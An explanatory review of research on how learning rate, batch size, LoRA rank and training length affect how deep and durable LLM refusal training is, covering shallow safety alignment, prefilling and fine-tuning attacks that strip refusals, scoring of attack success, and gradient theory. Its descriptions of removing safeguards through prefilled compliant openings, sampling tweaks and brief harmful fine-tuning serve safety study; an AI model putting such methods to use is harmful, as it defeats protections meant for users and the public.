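# How learning rate, batch size, LoRA rank and training length affect the depth and durability of safety fine-tuning

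## What do "shallow" and "general" mean, and which training settings are at issue?

Safety training is the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as how to break into a house. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large set of documents. A pre-trained model will continue almost any text, harmful or harmless, so a chatbot's tendency to refuse comes mostly from safety training. Researchers have found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, and that a short round of further training, even on harmless data, can undo much of its effect.

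Whoever trains a model chooses the size of each update, the number of examples used to compute it, the number of updates, and how freely the model's weights may change. Few studies have examined how far these settings determine how deep refusal goes and how long it lasts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate and the choice of optimizer affect safety.

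### Tokens, losses and preferences

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often. In standard notation, x is the request, y is the reply, and π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model gives the reply's t-th token, given the request and the reply's earlier tokens.

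In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply requests together with the replies they want. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those replies more probable. It does so by lowering the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Each token of the wanted reply adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training mostly pushes the model to make unlikely tokens more likely. In safety training, the wanted replies to harmful requests are refusals.

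Preference training uses comparisons between replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They then ask people which of two replies is better and fit a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when both models give every next token the same probability.

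Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where π_ref is the starting model and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability, relative to the starting model, faster than the rejected one does.

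### Learning rate, batch size and steps

At each step, the optimizer computes the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest change in the loss, and moves the weights to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets how far they move. Many training runs raise the learning rate from near zero to its full value over the early steps, called the warm-up, and lower it again towards the end.

The effective batch size is the number of examples averaged into one weight update. It can be larger than the batch that fits in a graphics card's memory, because software can add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. This is called gradient accumulation. For example, two cards that each process 4 examples at a time and accumulate gradients over 8 rounds give an effective batch size of 64.

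One pass through the training data is an epoch, and one update is a step. It follows that

steps = examples × epochs / effective batch size

Three epochs on 1,000 examples take about 188 steps at batch size 16 and about 47 at batch size 64. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used only five steps to fine-tune a safety-trained model on 10 harmful examples (five epochs at batch size 10). The model then gave fully harmful answers to half of their harmful test requests.

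Step counts matter because of the way the common optimizers work. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, or its close relative AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. That ratio seldom exceeds 1 in size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most, however steep the loss is. (Kingma and Ba note an exception. A weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step can jump further, by about 3.2 times the learning rate at their default settings.) Adding up the steps gives a crude ceiling:

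movement of any one weight ≲ learning rate × steps

At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the 188-step run can move a weight by at most about 0.0038, and the 47-step run by at most about 0.0009. If the learning rate changes during the run, the limit is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a steady decline to zero halves the limit.

Actual movement is usually well below the ceiling. When successive gradients point in different directions, the average m shrinks, the steps get smaller, and some of them cancel. At a fixed number of epochs, a run with smaller batches takes more steps, but its gradients are noisier, so its path is less direct. Comparing batch sizes this way therefore changes both the number of steps and the noise in each, and one cannot tell from the result alone which mattered.

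### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product gets added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take. The scaling factor α sets how much the product changes W. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

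Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a common size in models with about seven billion weights. LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 entries, 8 × 4,096 in each of B and A, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. But a low-rank change isn't necessarily small, because even a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large along its single direction.

A higher rank also doesn't by itself let the weights move further. Under LoRA, the movement ceiling applies to the entries of A and B. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, and the factor α/r divides that sum by r, so at a fixed α the ceiling on W's movement doesn't depend on rank. This fits the measurements in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Learning curves for different ranks nearly coincided early in training, and the best learning rate changed by less than a factor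 of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Later in training, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared learning rate can't use the best rate for both methods. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so a study that raises α along with the rank is in effect changing the learning rate too.

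Commonly used training settings vary widely. The search ranges in *PLoRA* (2025), a paper on training many LoRA adapters at once, run from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the learning rate, 1 to 32 for batch size, 8 to 128 for rank, and r/4 to 4r for α. Across these ranges, learning rate and batch size alone can change the limit on how far A and B can move by a factor of 640, with the same data and number of epochs.

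### Two stages of training

All of these settings are usually chosen twice, first by the developer for safety training and again for later fine-tuning, meaning any further training of a model that already refuses harmful requests. Often someone else chooses the settings for later fine-tuning, such as a company adapting the model to customer service, a hobbyist, or an attacker who wants to remove the refusals. That person controls every setting if the model has open weights, but may control very few through a developer's paid fine-tuning service. When Qi and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could set only the number of epochs.

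A high learning rate could plausibly deepen refusal during safety training but remove it during later fine-tuning, so the claim that "high learning rates are bad for safety" is ambiguous unless it specifies the stage. Most of the evidence concerns later fine-tuning, probably because those experiments are easier to run. A researcher can download a model that already refuses and train it for an hour, whereas varying the safety training means repeating it from the start.

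### Three meanings of "deep"

Safety training can be shallow or deep in several senses, and the same model's training can be deep in one sense and shallow in another.

Token depth is how far into a reply safety training has changed the model's next-token probabilities. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) coined the term "shallow safety alignment" for low token depth, where training has changed the output distribution mainly "over the very first few output tokens". One test is prefilling, in which the researcher fixes the opening of the model's reply, for instance as "Sure, here's a detailed guide", and checks whether the model continues or recovers and refuses. Another is to compute the KL divergence between the model before and after safety training at each token position.

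Durability is how much refusal survives a given amount of later fine-tuning. A durability claim has to include that amount, because a model may keep its refusals through 50 steps and lose them by 500.

Safety training is "general" if the trained behaviour also appears on inputs and tasks unlike those in the training data. A model that learned to refuse English questions about weapons may or may not refuse the same questions in Swahili, or refuse to order the materials when it is operating a web browser. Bad behaviour can generalize too. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code.

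Suppose a developer trains a hypothetical Model P on thousands of English requests about weapons. In many of the examples, the reply starts to comply and then switches to a refusal. Model P now refuses even after a researcher prefills 50 tokens of a harmful answer, so its token depth is good. A shop then fine-tunes it on 500 polite exchanges about parcel deliveries and it stops refusing, so its durability is poor. Its generalization was also poor, because even before the shop's fine-tuning it would have answered the same requests in Swahili. A hypothetical Model Q has the opposite profile. It refuses in forty languages and keeps refusing after a thousand steps of later fine-tuning, but it complies whenever the reply opens with "Sure". An experiment on one of these properties is therefore weak evidence about the other two, unless someone has shown that they are correlated.

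### How researchers score refusal

To measure refusal, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the replies that help. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is the attack success rate (ASR), and a lower rate is safer. Some researchers, including Qi and colleagues in 2024, call the same ratio the "harmfulness rate" when no attack is involved. Here, ASR refers to both.

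Two lists recur. HEx-PHI, which grew out of the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. AdvBench has 520. It was the most reused dataset among the 76 papers on adversarial testing that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*

The simplest way to score a reply is keyword matching, in which a script searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as harmful. Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper gives examples of both false negatives and false positives. One model gave instructions for knocking a website offline but added that such attacks are illegal and unethical, and the script counted the reply as a refusal because of those words. Another model, asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, wrote one concluding that no link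 exists, and the script counted it as harmful.

That paper also uses GPT-4 as a judge. The researchers gave it the usage policy, the request, the reply and a scoring guide, and had it rate each reply from 1 to 5; only a 5 counted as harmful. A third kind of scorer is a classifier that flags unsafe text. The choice of scorer greatly affects the ASR. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions and answers, Qi and colleagues report an ASR of 44.55% by keywords, 31.8% by the GPT-4 judge and 1.81% by OpenAI's moderation classifier.

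A single correction factor can't convert between scorers, because some overcount harmful replies and others undercount them. Wan and colleagues applied eight scorers to identical replies from attacked models. On 520 replies from one Llama 3 model, a human annotator found 5.0% harmful. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave the highest figure, 7.7%, in part because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, while a different classifier gave 1.9%. The result also depends on the cutoff. With the same 1-to-5 ratings, counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

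How far to trust model judges is unsettled. The best judge prompt in Wan and colleagues' comparison agreed well with their annotator, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit against 6,442 human-verified samples, found that under adversarial attack such judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Both results can be right, because the audit covered various attacks and models, while Wan and colleagues' human labels cover a single attack. Most fine-tuning studies send plain requests with no attack in the prompt, which should be easier to judge, though this is an expectation rather than a finding.

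Even with a perfect judge, results would vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on the same harmless data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. When they sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, the share of harmful requests fulfilled after four epochs could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. The limited number of test requests adds further error. With 330 requests and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can shift the measured rate by about five percentage points either way.

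Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be fairly compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each validly measures its own quantity. They liken a common failure to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Their analysis covers attacks through prompts, not fine-tuning, but the same conditions apply. An ASR of 30% in one paper and 15% in another may reflect different requests, judges, cutoffs or temperatures, so readers can infer almost nothing from them about which learning rate was safer. A comparison is informative when it comes from a single study in which the researchers changed one setting, kept the scoring fixed, and found a gap clearly wider than the nine points that Fraser and colleagues got from changing only the seed.

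## How do we know that refusal training acts mainly on the first tokens?

The first evidence comes from three experiments in the 2024 paper in which Qi and colleagues coined the term "shallow safety alignment". They used two open models with about seven billion weights each, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each comes as a base model, which has had only pre-training, and a chat model, which has also had safety training, so comparing the two shows what the later training changed.

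### A refusal opening makes a base model look safe

Nearly all of a chat model's refusals start with the same few words. On the HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When Gu, Wang and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to the same Llama model, every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill" (*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, 2025).

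Qi and colleagues then tested the base models, which had no safety training. They started each reply with such an opening, let the base model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the result.

| Opening fixed in advance | Llama-2-7B base, harmful replies | Gemma-7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

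With no fixed opening, the chat versions gave harmful replies to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. So fixing the first five or six words of the reply was enough to make a base model about as safe as a chat model on this test. This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what was asked, and a base model has learned that pattern from its pre-training documents.

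Safety training could therefore produce a near-perfect score just by making a few opening words very likely. This experiment shows that this is possible, but not that real safety training works this way.

### The change fades along the reply

To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model token by token. They needed harmful text to compare them on, so they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, a copy that no longer refused, answer the HEx-PHI requests. At each position k, they gave both versions the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

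D_KL( π_chat(· | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<ₖ₎) )

A value near zero means both models would continue the harmful answer in the same way. For Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. Training also changed the later predictions, but much less, which *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes to weak gradients at later positions.

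A falling curve isn't by itself a sign of poor safety training, because any two competent models tend to agree more as a text gets longer and the earlier words narrow down what can come next. Qi and colleagues point out that Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues had already seen the differences between base and chat models fade this way outside safety. The fading matters here because the text is harmful, so where the chat model predicts the same words as its base model, it will probably continue the harmful answer.

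The comparison with a base model also mixes the effects of refusal training with those of other chat training, such as learning to answer questions and format lists. When Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the base model gave a higher probability than the trained model did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words. In addition, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the harmful answers, so the curves only show how Llama and Gemma behave on another model's text.

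Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, avoided both problems, though they measured the effect of an instruction to refuse rather than of safety training. They had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, write 500 replies to harmful requests. They then compared its predictions at each token of those replies with those of an identical copy that had an instruction to refuse placed before the request. Because the two copies have the same weights, only the instruction can make their predictions differ. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at words like "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", even after the researchers allowed for how early those words occur. Safety training need not act on the same tokens as an instruction does, but the pattern is the same.

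### Two factors in one probability

A low rate of harmful replies says little about token depth. To give a harmful reply, a model has to open compliantly and then continue harmfully, so the probability is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a compliant opening to 0 but leaves the probability of a harmful continuation after such an opening at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives a harmful reply when it writes its own opening. It still gives one whenever a compliant opening is supplied for it.

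Some invented numbers show how a shallow model and a deep one can get the same score:

| | P(compliant opening) | P(harmful rest, given that opening) | P(harmful reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| After shallow training | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| After deep training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |

Both trained models give a harmful reply about once in 1,100 attempts. When someone else writes the opening of the reply, the shallow model's reply is harmful 90% of the time and the deep model's 1% of the time.

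Prefilling measures the second factor directly. Qi and colleagues placed the first tokens of the harmful answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply and let the model continue. Its ASR, which was close to zero without prefilling, rose as follows:

| Harmful tokens prefilled | ASR |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the rise in harmful replies comes from the first five prefilled tokens, and the difference between prefilling 20 and 40 tokens is within the variation between runs. Even with 40 tokens prefilled, 43% of the replies were not harmful. This is only weak evidence of deeper protection, because the base model also gave no harmful answer to about 31% of the same requests when it wrote its own opening.

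This is the strongest of the three experiments because it measures behaviour and doesn't depend on a comparison with the base model. But it shares the weakness that another model wrote the harmful text.

An attacker can also make an unusual opening more likely without writing it, by changing sampling settings such as the temperature, and the model may then continue from that opening. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests from the same chat model by trying a range of settings. The two-factor account explains this well, but so does the number of attempts, because repeated attempts raise the success rate against any model that isn't perfectly safe.

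### Newer and larger models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and developers have changed their safety training since. Later prefilling tests suggest that the weakness persists. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) evaluated 32 recent open models and found that fixing the start of the response multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested much longer prefills. These were the beginnings of answers, averaging more than 3,500 tokens, from a GPT model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests at length. On AdvBench, 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer prefills, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. With 500 tokens, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the requests.

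These rates aren't comparable with the attack success rates above, because Zhang and colleagues used keyword matching on the next 50 tokens. Some replies counted as non-refusals may therefore have been harmless, but the fall is too large for that to explain all of it.

### Harm stays readable deep into a reply

A model that continues a harmful answer may have no internal record that the text is harmful, or it may have one that no longer affects what it writes. Zhang and colleagues found good evidence for the second possibility.

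In a chat model's input, a short fixed marker precedes the assistant's turn. The researchers inserted a copy of this marker partway through a reply and recorded the model's hidden state there (the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token). They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy on conversations outside its training data. Probes that used the hidden state at the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse. The marker probe detected close to 100% of the prefilled harmful answers at every depth tested, up to 2,500 tokens.

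A probe can find information that the model never uses. Several hundred tokens of instructions for a crime are also easy to recognize, and a model that predicts text well probably represents the text's topic even without refusal training. The model's behavior after the marker is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker and let the model continue writing, it often refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens, with no change to its weights.

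So the model could still refuse, but something about the position in the reply had kept it from doing so. This fits the idea of low token depth rather well, because the marker signals the start of a new reply, which is where safety training has taught the model to refuse. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, although the probe still detected the harm in them almost perfectly.

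An experiment by Bach and colleagues supports the same conclusion. At each step of a reply, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more than the trained model did, in proportion to the gap. This exaggerates the changes made by safety training and chat training. With four harmful tokens prefilled, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and its results on most ordinary benchmarks changed by only a point or two. The small differences that training leaves at later positions therefore seem to favour refusal already, but they seem too weak to change the outcome unless amplified.

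"Shallow" thus describes the model's output. The model's internal representation of a harmful request may persist much further into the reply than its tendency to refuse.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, so their first tokens are no longer the first tokens of a refusal. Few measurements by token position exist for these models, and the results are mixed.

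Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately used shallowness in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write two short lines before every reply. One line assesses what the user really wants, and the other states a decision, such as COMPLY or REFUSE. They then measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the same model given the same instructions but not the training. The divergence was spread over the stretch where the assessment normally falls, rather than peaking at the first token. It was highest near the decision and faded after it.

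The match with the decision is only approximate. To compare the models on identical text, Ma and colleagues used the original model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision line. They took the decision's usual position from replies the trained model had written. They also switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning for this measurement, so the curve doesn't show what happens along a long chain of thought.

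Their experiments on the decision line are more convincing. On 104 held-out harmful requests, writing REFUSE into that line made even the untrained models completely safe, much as a refusal opening had done for the base models in 2024. Writing COMPLY made the untrained models far less safe, while the trained models stayed well above them. The researchers then wrote REFUSE and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama lost its safety gradually, but the trained Qwen3 ended up no better than the untrained one at greater depths. Training had moved the decisive tokens from the opening words to the decision line, and in Qwen3 it had added little protection beyond them. (Training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal is a more direct way to add it.)

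Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a quite different curve in *SAVeR²*. They used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to look for harmful intent while thinking, with separate rewards for safe reasoning, harmless content, agreement between reasoning and answer, and useful advice. The KL divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data, which they take as evidence of deep alignment.

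That conclusion may be too strong. Their method begins by teaching the model to imitate a set pattern: assess the request, identify the harm, justify the judgement, refuse, and suggest something safer. A model that has learned to write a long analysis in a new style will diverge from the earlier model at every token of the analysis, even at tokens that don't make refusal more secure. High divergence shows only that training changed the text at those positions. Testing whether the model would still refuse after a harmful start requires prefilling one.

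Learning to reason about safety also doesn't affect every reply equally. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models to imitate larger models' reasoning about safety policies, and sampled eight replies to each harmful request. Many requests that drew an unsafe reply drew safe ones more than half the time. In the half-billion-weight model they show in detail, unsafe replies diverged less from the original model on average than safe ones, so the model may have returned to its earlier behaviour. They averaged the divergence over the whole text, so their result can't show at which token this happens.

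*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined how early the choice between refusing and complying is settled in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first thinking token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply near its end, which means much of the decision was in place before the model wrote anything.

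Ri and colleagues also tested whether early thinking determines the outcome or only predicts it. They cut each chain of thought short and sampled eight final answers from the same beginning. With only the first 20% of the thinking, the eight answers nearly always had the same outcome, either refusal or compliance. Later in the thinking, the model often appeared to weigh the question, going back and forth between reasons to refuse and reasons to help. About 74% of these shifts came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already had the same outcome.

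These measurements cover only finished models, not the same models before safety training, so they show where the decision to refuse or comply is made but not where the training had its effect. They are still evidence against the idea that a long chain of thought gives a model many more chances to change that decision. When Ri and colleagues compared answers with thinking switched on and off, between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Thinking did not make any model both less likely to help with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

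## Why does training concentrate on the first tokens?

Qi and colleagues, who described shallow safety alignment in 2024, suggested that it arises because ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse after it has started to comply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people wrote, and people don't naturally write replies that start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on replies that the model itself writes. Once the model opens nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

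This explains why the model learns so little about harmful openings, but not why training changes its predictions most at the first few tokens of a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning counts every token in the loss, and one refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. Several later papers try to derive the effect from the mathematics of training.

### Refusals that continue themselves

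In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a base model already continues a refusal once one has begun. Only the opening is unlikely, so training has little to correct after it. They call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of replies if, for every reply y in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which every token satisfies

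π_base(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) > 1 − ε

After t_c, the base model is nearly certain of the next token. Lyu and colleagues assume this for both refusals and harmful replies. Any finite reply meets the definition if t_c can be its last token, so the assumption is meaningful only when t_c is small.

Their definition of shallow alignment has two conditions. For any tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, there must be positions t₁ ≤ t₂ such that:

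- before t₁, the KL divergence between the training data's next-token distribution and the trained model's is below ε₁;
- after t₂, the trained model's distribution is within ε₂ of the base model's.

The first condition says that training worked on the opening, which they take as given. They set out to prove the second.

### The gradient from a single token

The core of the argument is a short calculation. A language model first computes a score, or logit, zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

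pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the target token has probability p, its loss is −log p, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the token's own logit has size 1 − p. For example, if the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.02 under the base model, its gradient has size 0.98. A later token with a probability of 0.95 has a gradient of size 0.05, so the first token's gradient is about 20 times larger.

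The update also lowers the other tokens' logits, and the magnitudes of their gradients also add up to 1 − p. The total across all tokens is therefore 2(1 − p). *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this total to measure the size of a token's update.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the effect at the logits persists back through the network. Under mild conditions, the size of a token's gradient at every layer lies between two fixed multiples of 1 − p. When they trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on logic puzzles, the gradient over all its weights was also roughly proportional to 1 − p. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with probabilities below 0.2 produced a gradient 4.09 times as large as the gradient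 from all tokens together, while tokens with probabilities above 0.8 produced a gradient half as large as that total. Some tokens can produce a larger gradient than all of them together because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. Both papers study reinforcement learning for reasoning, but the factor comes from the softmax and should carry over to safety training.

### From one token to a training run

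To extend this to a whole training run, Lyu and colleagues ask how much the probabilities at a late position can change at all. The softmax Jacobian A is a matrix that lists how much each probability changes when each logit changes. If p is the column of all next-token probabilities, then

A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares can't exceed their sum. The sum of their squares equals ‖A‖², the sum of all the squared entries of A. Their plain sum is 1 − Σpᵢ². If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, it follows that

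‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σpᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

So when the model is nearly certain of the next token, a change in the logits barely changes the probabilities.

The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. Lyu and colleagues assume that the gradient of the logits with respect to the weights never exceeds a constant C. By the chain rule, the gradient of the late probabilities is then smaller than C√(2ε).

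In supervised fine-tuning, each token contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability. A late token therefore contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). In DPO, the gradient for a pair of replies is the sum of the refusal's token gradients minus the sum of the harmful reply's, multiplied by a weight between 0 and β. The same bound, multiplied by that weight, applies to each late token in both replies.

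Late predictions therefore change little, both because late tokens produce weak gradients and because late predictions respond weakly when the gradients of early tokens change the weights. The second reason extends the argument to harmful text in supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains only on refusals. The argument also covers DPO, where the rejected replies contain harmful continuations, so a lack of harmful text in the data can't be the whole explanation there.

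The theorem follows these bounds through many steps of plain gradient descent. Each step makes the late tokens slightly less certain, which slightly loosens the bound for the next step. The total change in the prediction at any late position is at most

2S√ε + S², where S = α × learning rate × steps × G

Here G is the largest gradient norm during the run, and α is a constant that depends on C and on how sharply the predictions curve as the weights move. The theorem's guarantee applies only if S is small enough to keep this total below ε₂. This condition limits the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the same product that caps how far Adam can move a weight.

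### How certain is the base model?

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far from 1. They call this a "soft" analogue of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible.

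It's much weaker support than the theorem needs. With p = 0.5, the late gradient is 0.5, and the first token's advantage shrinks from about 20 to about 2. At ε = 0.5, the bound on the Jacobian is also uninformative, because it only limits ‖A‖² to below 1, which is true of every softmax. If S is 0.1, a late prediction can change by at most 0.055 when ε is 0.05 and by at most 0.151 when ε is 0.5. The second limit holds for any model, however uncertain.

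The gradients of the later tokens can also add up to more than those of the opening tokens, because there are so many of them. Suppose a 325-token refusal has 5 opening tokens at p = 0.02 and 320 later ones at p = 0.95. The gradient sizes add up to 4.9 for the opening tokens and 16 for the later ones. If the later tokens were at p = 0.5, their total would be 160. Lyu and colleagues' bound on the combined late gradient also grows with the number of late tokens, so it can't show that the opening dominates a long reply.

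The first tokens may still dominate for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. If the refusals in the training data begin as uniformly as those of the trained models, nearly every example trains the model towards the same few opening words, and the gradients add up. Later tokens differ from one refusal to the next, so their gradients point in many directions and partly cancel. Much of the gradient from later tokens probably also concerns wording. A token may have a probability of 0.5 because "fulfil your request" and "help with that" are both natural continuations, and learning to prefer one makes the model no safer. Both points are inferences, but they would explain why predictions of later tokens change little even though the measured probabilities leave plenty of room for change.

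### Are later positions undertrained?

In 2025, Bach and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, which they call incomplete learning. They argue that the training signal at later positions is too weak to finish changing the model's preferences there, for two reasons. The first is that later tokens have longer chains of dependency, and their signal is diluted as it passes through attention over a longer context. The second is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many loss terms, whereas a late token contributes only to its own loss term.

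The first reason seems doubtful for transformers. A transformer computes every position with the same number of layers, and attention connects each position directly to all earlier ones. During supervised fine-tuning, the earlier tokens come from the training data, so the gradient for token 300 doesn't have to pass through 299 generation steps. The second reason is partly right, since gradients from later losses do flow back through the model's internal states at earlier positions. But those gradients train the model to make better predictions at the later positions. All positions also share the same weights, so early positions have no separate weights that could receive more training.

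The size of the gradient from the loss at each position would settle the question. Bach and colleagues define this quantity but report differences in the models' outputs instead. Their main indicator is the number of "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. Among 100 candidate tokens at each position, they counted about 45 base-favoured tokens in the first few positions of harmful replies and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless replies.

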